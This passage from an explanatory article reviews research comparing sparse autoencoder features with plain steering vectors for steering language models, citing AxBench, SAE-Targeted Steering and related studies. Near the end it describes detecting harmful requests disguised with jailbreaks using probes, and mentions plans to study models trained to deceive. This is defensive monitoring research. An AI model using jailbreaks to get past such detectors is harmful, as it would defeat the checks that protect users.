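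Kharlapenko and colleagues then started from the SAE's feature amounts and adjusted them by gradient descent, rewarding good performance on the task and penalising the total feature amount. This cut the number of active features from about 100 to between 8 and 15, and the resulting vectors worked at least as well as the originals. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues later found in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025) that the method removed 50–80% of active features across several Gemma models and SAEs while preserving the vectors' effect.

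So an SAE's dictionary can contain the directions needed for a good vector even when its encoder sets their strengths poorly. The same may be true of the wedding vector, though nobody has reported trying this method on it. Success with task vectors is weaker evidence about what the original vectors contained, because gradient descent can find a new solution instead of cleaning up the old one. Some dense features remained after the adjustment, and removing them did significant harm. As with " constantly", a feature that looks irrelevant to a researcher may still affect the model's behavior.

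### Would averaging many prompt pairs help?

Another suggestion in the comments on the Google DeepMind update was to average over many prompt pairs, as in Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). The commenter expected more of the spurious features to cancel, leaving a better vector made of fewer features. The reply called this a good hypothesis but said the team had not tried it.

Averaging over many pairs shrinks irrelevant features that come from accidents of wording. If such a feature varies randomly around zero from pair to pair, averaging $n$ pairs divides its typical size by $\sqrt{n}$, so a size of 20 falls to 2 over 100 pairs. But a feature that every pair shares doesn't shrink. If each positive sentence needed padding, the space features would remain however many pairs the researcher used.

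Mayne and colleagues averaged their vectors over many pairs, and their SAE still decomposed them badly, so averaging doesn't make an SAE reliable on a finished vector. They also ran the SAE on each prompt separately and averaged the differences in feature amounts. For each of seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 largest differences were negative. Negative amounts are therefore unlikely to matter only because of one badly matched pair of sentences.

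Some evidence suggests that averaged vectors still contain removable noise. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) picked the SAE features that best separated positive from negative examples and multiplied their amounts by 10 or more. They then added the reconstruction error back in and averaged as usual. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of difference vectors by 2 to 16 percentage points on all six concepts tested. With 50 test prompts per concept, the smallest gain is one extra success. They also tried up to 35 combinations of settings for the SAE version, which gave it more chances to do well by luck.

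## Do SAE features beat plain steering vectors in later tests?

In the broadest later comparisons, a single SAE feature usually steered worse than a plain vector made by averaging activation differences. Features did better when researchers first checked how each one affects the output, though those scores are hard to compare fairly with the plain vectors'. Using an SAE to design a vector, instead of taking one from its dictionary, did better than both.

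### Anger and weddings on a newer model

Seven months after the GPT-2 XL test, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics, including anger and weddings. Their plain vector was a version of CAA. The feature was whichever one in a public SAE matched the topic. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, rated the texts from 1 to 10 for topic and for coherence. The researchers rescaled the two average ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. This table gives the best score at any steering strength, including results for the larger Gemma-2-9B:

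| Topic and model | Plain vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, 2B | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| Weddings, 2B | 0.177 | 0.263 |
| Anger, 9B | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Weddings, 9B | 0.222 | 0.285 |
| Average of nine topics, 2B | 0.217 | 0.129 |
| Average of nine topics, 9B | 0.253 | 0.218 |

On GPT-2 XL, the feature had beaten the plain steering vector for anger, and the vector built from selected features had lost to it for weddings. In this test, both results were reversed on both models. Across all nine topics, the feature beat the plain vector on two with the smaller model and on five with the larger one.

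Unsteered text from the 2B model had a coherence score of 0.64, so steered text that was just as coherent and entirely on topic would score about 0.64. By that standard, neither method produced anger well.

This was not a replication, because almost everything had changed:

| | GPT-2 XL test | Gemma test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vector | One pair of prompts, subtracted position by position | Average over sets of prompts and over positions |
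| Features | The strongest on "ger"; seven together for weddings | Usually one per topic |
| Positions edited | A few near the start | Every token |
| Opening words for anger | "I think you're" | "I think" |
| Scoring | Word list and prediction loss | AI judge |

Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal. Averaging over many prompts removes quirks of wording, so the anger feature was compared with a stronger steering vector than the difference between "Anger" and "Calm". The anger feature also no longer benefited from the prompt "I think you're", which an insult completes naturally. Conmy and Nanda had not reported testing a single wedding feature on its own, so the later win on weddings doesn't contradict their result.

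The scores above are corrected. A GitHub user found a bug in the researchers' own code for CAA, so the researchers fixed it and regenerated the results.

### Using an SAE to design a vector

One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on month names that follow a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues added this feature, the model wrote the digits of years. This makes sense because a year often comes next in a date, but it would not help a researcher who wanted text about months. Another feature is active on the word "say", and adding it made "hello" more common.

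These are hand-picked examples, and many features do produce what they detect. Adding a wedding feature mostly increased the activity of that feature and of another for wedding invitations. This may be why weddings were one of the two topics on which a feature beat the plain vector in the 2B model.

To find such effects, the researchers add a vector at layer 12 and let the model write many short texts. They run the finished texts back through the model, record the SAE's feature activations, and subtract the averages for unsteered texts:

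$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})]$$

The result $\mathbf{y}$ has one number per feature, which measures the change in how often or how strongly that feature appears in the model's text.

Their steering method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), works backwards from a wanted effect to a vector. The researchers measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any vector $\mathbf{v}$:

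$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}\mathbf{M} + \mathbf{b}$$

Column $\mathbf{M}_j$ of the matrix describes how each component of the vector changes feature $j$. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and $\mathbf{M}_j$ were $(3, 4)$. If the feature's own direction were $(1, 0)$, adding it would raise the feature by 3, leaving aside the constant $\mathbf{b}$. Dividing $\mathbf{M}_j$ by its length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which would raise the feature by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, the largest predicted rise for any vector of length 1.

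The constant $\mathbf{b}$ captures changes that steering tends to cause whichever vector is added, mostly in features that are active on a large share of tokens. SAE-TS subtracts a direction associated with those changes:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{\mathbf{M}_j}{\|\mathbf{M}_j\|} - \frac{\mathbf{M}\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{M}\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The researchers then rescale $\mathbf{s}$ to length 1 and try it at different strengths.

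The training data partly accounts for side effects on other features, though the formula seems to ignore them. Before measuring a vector, the researchers set its strength so that it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small, and fitting the formula to these measurements steers it away from such vectors. The more obvious approach, using a pseudoinverse to solve for a vector that changes only the target, averaged just 0.120.

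On Gemma-2-2B, SAE-TS averaged 0.360, against 0.217 for the plain vector and 0.129 for the SAE feature. London was an extreme case, with scores of 0.538, 0.048 and 0.006 respectively. Without London, SAE-TS still led the plain vector by 0.338 to 0.238. Its lead was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.338 to 0.253. On that model, SAE-TS and the plain vector each scored higher on four topics and nearly tied on anger.

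Some of the gain may come from how the judge scores texts. Subtracting only the direction that SAE-TS subtracts, without steering toward a topic, raised the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72. It also filled the texts with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspected that the judge might rate such texts as more coherent. This increase of about an eighth is probably too small to explain the whole lead on the 2B model.

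### Hundreds of concepts instead of nine

*AxBench* compares steering methods on 500 concepts for each model and layer it covers. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept that the instruction doesn't mention. A language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($C$), the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

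Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single zero rating makes the whole score zero, so text that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit.

These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
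| SAE feature, matched by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The plain steering vector here is difference-in-means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

The plain vector beat the SAE feature clearly at layer 20 but narrowly at layer 31. Prompting did far better than either, so a user who only wanted the model to mention a concept would have had little reason to use them.

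The plain vector method had an advantage because it used labelled examples of each concept, while the first SAE method relied on an existing description of the feature. The SAE method in the last row of the table removes much of that advantage by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detects the concept, but the scores barely change. Better detection did not lead to better steering, which is consistent with the month feature.

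### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues argued that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs by using features that don't affect the output in the expected way. To screen features, they first find the 20 words that a feature should promote, using much the same calculation as Conmy and Nanda's check on the anger feature. They then test the prediction in the running model. They amplify the feature on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest among the next-token predictions:

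$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $r$ is the word's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a word near the top of the ranking, $P$ is almost equal to $p$, so the output score $S_{\text{out}}$ is roughly the probability that the feature gives to one of its own words. The score was 0.81 for the "hair" feature, which steered well, and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature, which did not.

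Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average *AxBench* score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Both filtered scores are well above the difference-in-means scores, and the filtered features also beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues called this a two- to threefold improvement, but they were comparing their filtered features with the original *AxBench* scores. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than the original ones, perhaps because their experiment used a different judge and sample of instructions. In their own experiment, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

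A bigger problem is that the filter removes concepts along with features. If a concept's feature fails the test, the SAE average leaves out that concept, but the difference-in-means average still covers all 500. The remaining concepts might also be easier to steer toward with a plain vector. A fair comparison would score both methods on only those concepts, with the same instructions and judge.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found more evidence that a feature's interpretability is a poor guide to how well it steers. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared the interpretability of each SAE's features with how well those features steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, meaning that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. They then selected features by how much amplifying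 them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This gave steering scores 52.5% higher on average than selection by output score. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

### Starting from human labels

A feature can also fail because its description is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the public descriptions, which language models had written, with tags people had given to posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They measured each feature's activity as the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, then compared that activity with tags such as "baseball". Among the features that met a minimum output score, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

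With these features and labels, steering scored close to LoRA on *AxBench* and matched it for several forums. Prompting still scored higher. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

As with Arad and colleagues' filter, the concepts were not the original 500. Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags for which the SAE had a good feature, and took most of their baselines from *AxBench*, which had used other concepts and nearby layers. Their new labels also improved prompting, possibly because they were simpler for the model. They argued that simpler labels could not explain all of the features' improvement, since the features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating, where they had previously scored much lower. This is good evidence that the new labels suit the features, but it doesn't show that the features would beat plain vectors made for the same tags.

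Surprisingly, removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference. Choosing features by detection worked here, although it had not helped in *AxBench*. One possible reason is that *AxBench* requires a feature for every concept on its list, even if the best match is poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard tags without a close match.

Their examples also show how an AI judge can make mistakes. Steering with a feature labelled "ornithology" produced a biography that described Walt Disney as a plain little bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it zero for the concept, which made its overall score zero. Such mistakes can lower any method's score, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

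### Arithmetic and formatting

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single features directly with plain vectors on tasks that don't need an AI judge. Some were arithmetic problems in words, from the GSM8K and SVAMP collections. Others required a particular format, with steering taking the place of the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

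| Task | Plain vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| SVAMP, Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 68.6 |
| Answer in JSON, a data format | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| Answer in lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Answer in capitals | 65.5 | 81.6 |

With two other arithmetic collections included, the feature beat the plain vector in seven of eight arithmetic comparisons. This is the most favourable direct result for features among these later tests, but neither kind of vector seems to have added much reasoning ability. Starting the 2B model's answer with the word "Since" gave 16.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering with the feature. On the 9B model, the plain vector made answers begin with "First", and supplying that word without any steering gave 53.9%. Showing the models eight worked examples worked better than either vector, giving 27.2% on the 2B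 model and 69.6% on the 9B model.

The formatting results also show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect in steering. The feature that worked best for capital letters had a description about rules and conditions in user agreements, which did not mention capital letters. A feature with a JSON-related description produced no correct JSON answers.

### The team's change of direction

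In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. Their evidence came from detecting harmful requests, not steering. Some of these requests were disguised with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

They compared SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers that look for one learned direction in a model's activations. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

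Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations. The reconstructions seemed to lose information about harmful intent, much as the reconstruction of the wedding vector seemed to lose some of what made the original work.

The team called these results disheartening but said that they alone would not have led it to change direction. Parallel projects, some involving team members, had also found negative results when using SAEs for probing, removing knowledge from models and, in *AxBench*, steering. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

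Smith and colleagues still saw some uses for SAEs. Their SAEs had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. They expected SAEs to help explore unexplained model behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. They planned next to compare related models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason in writing before they answer.
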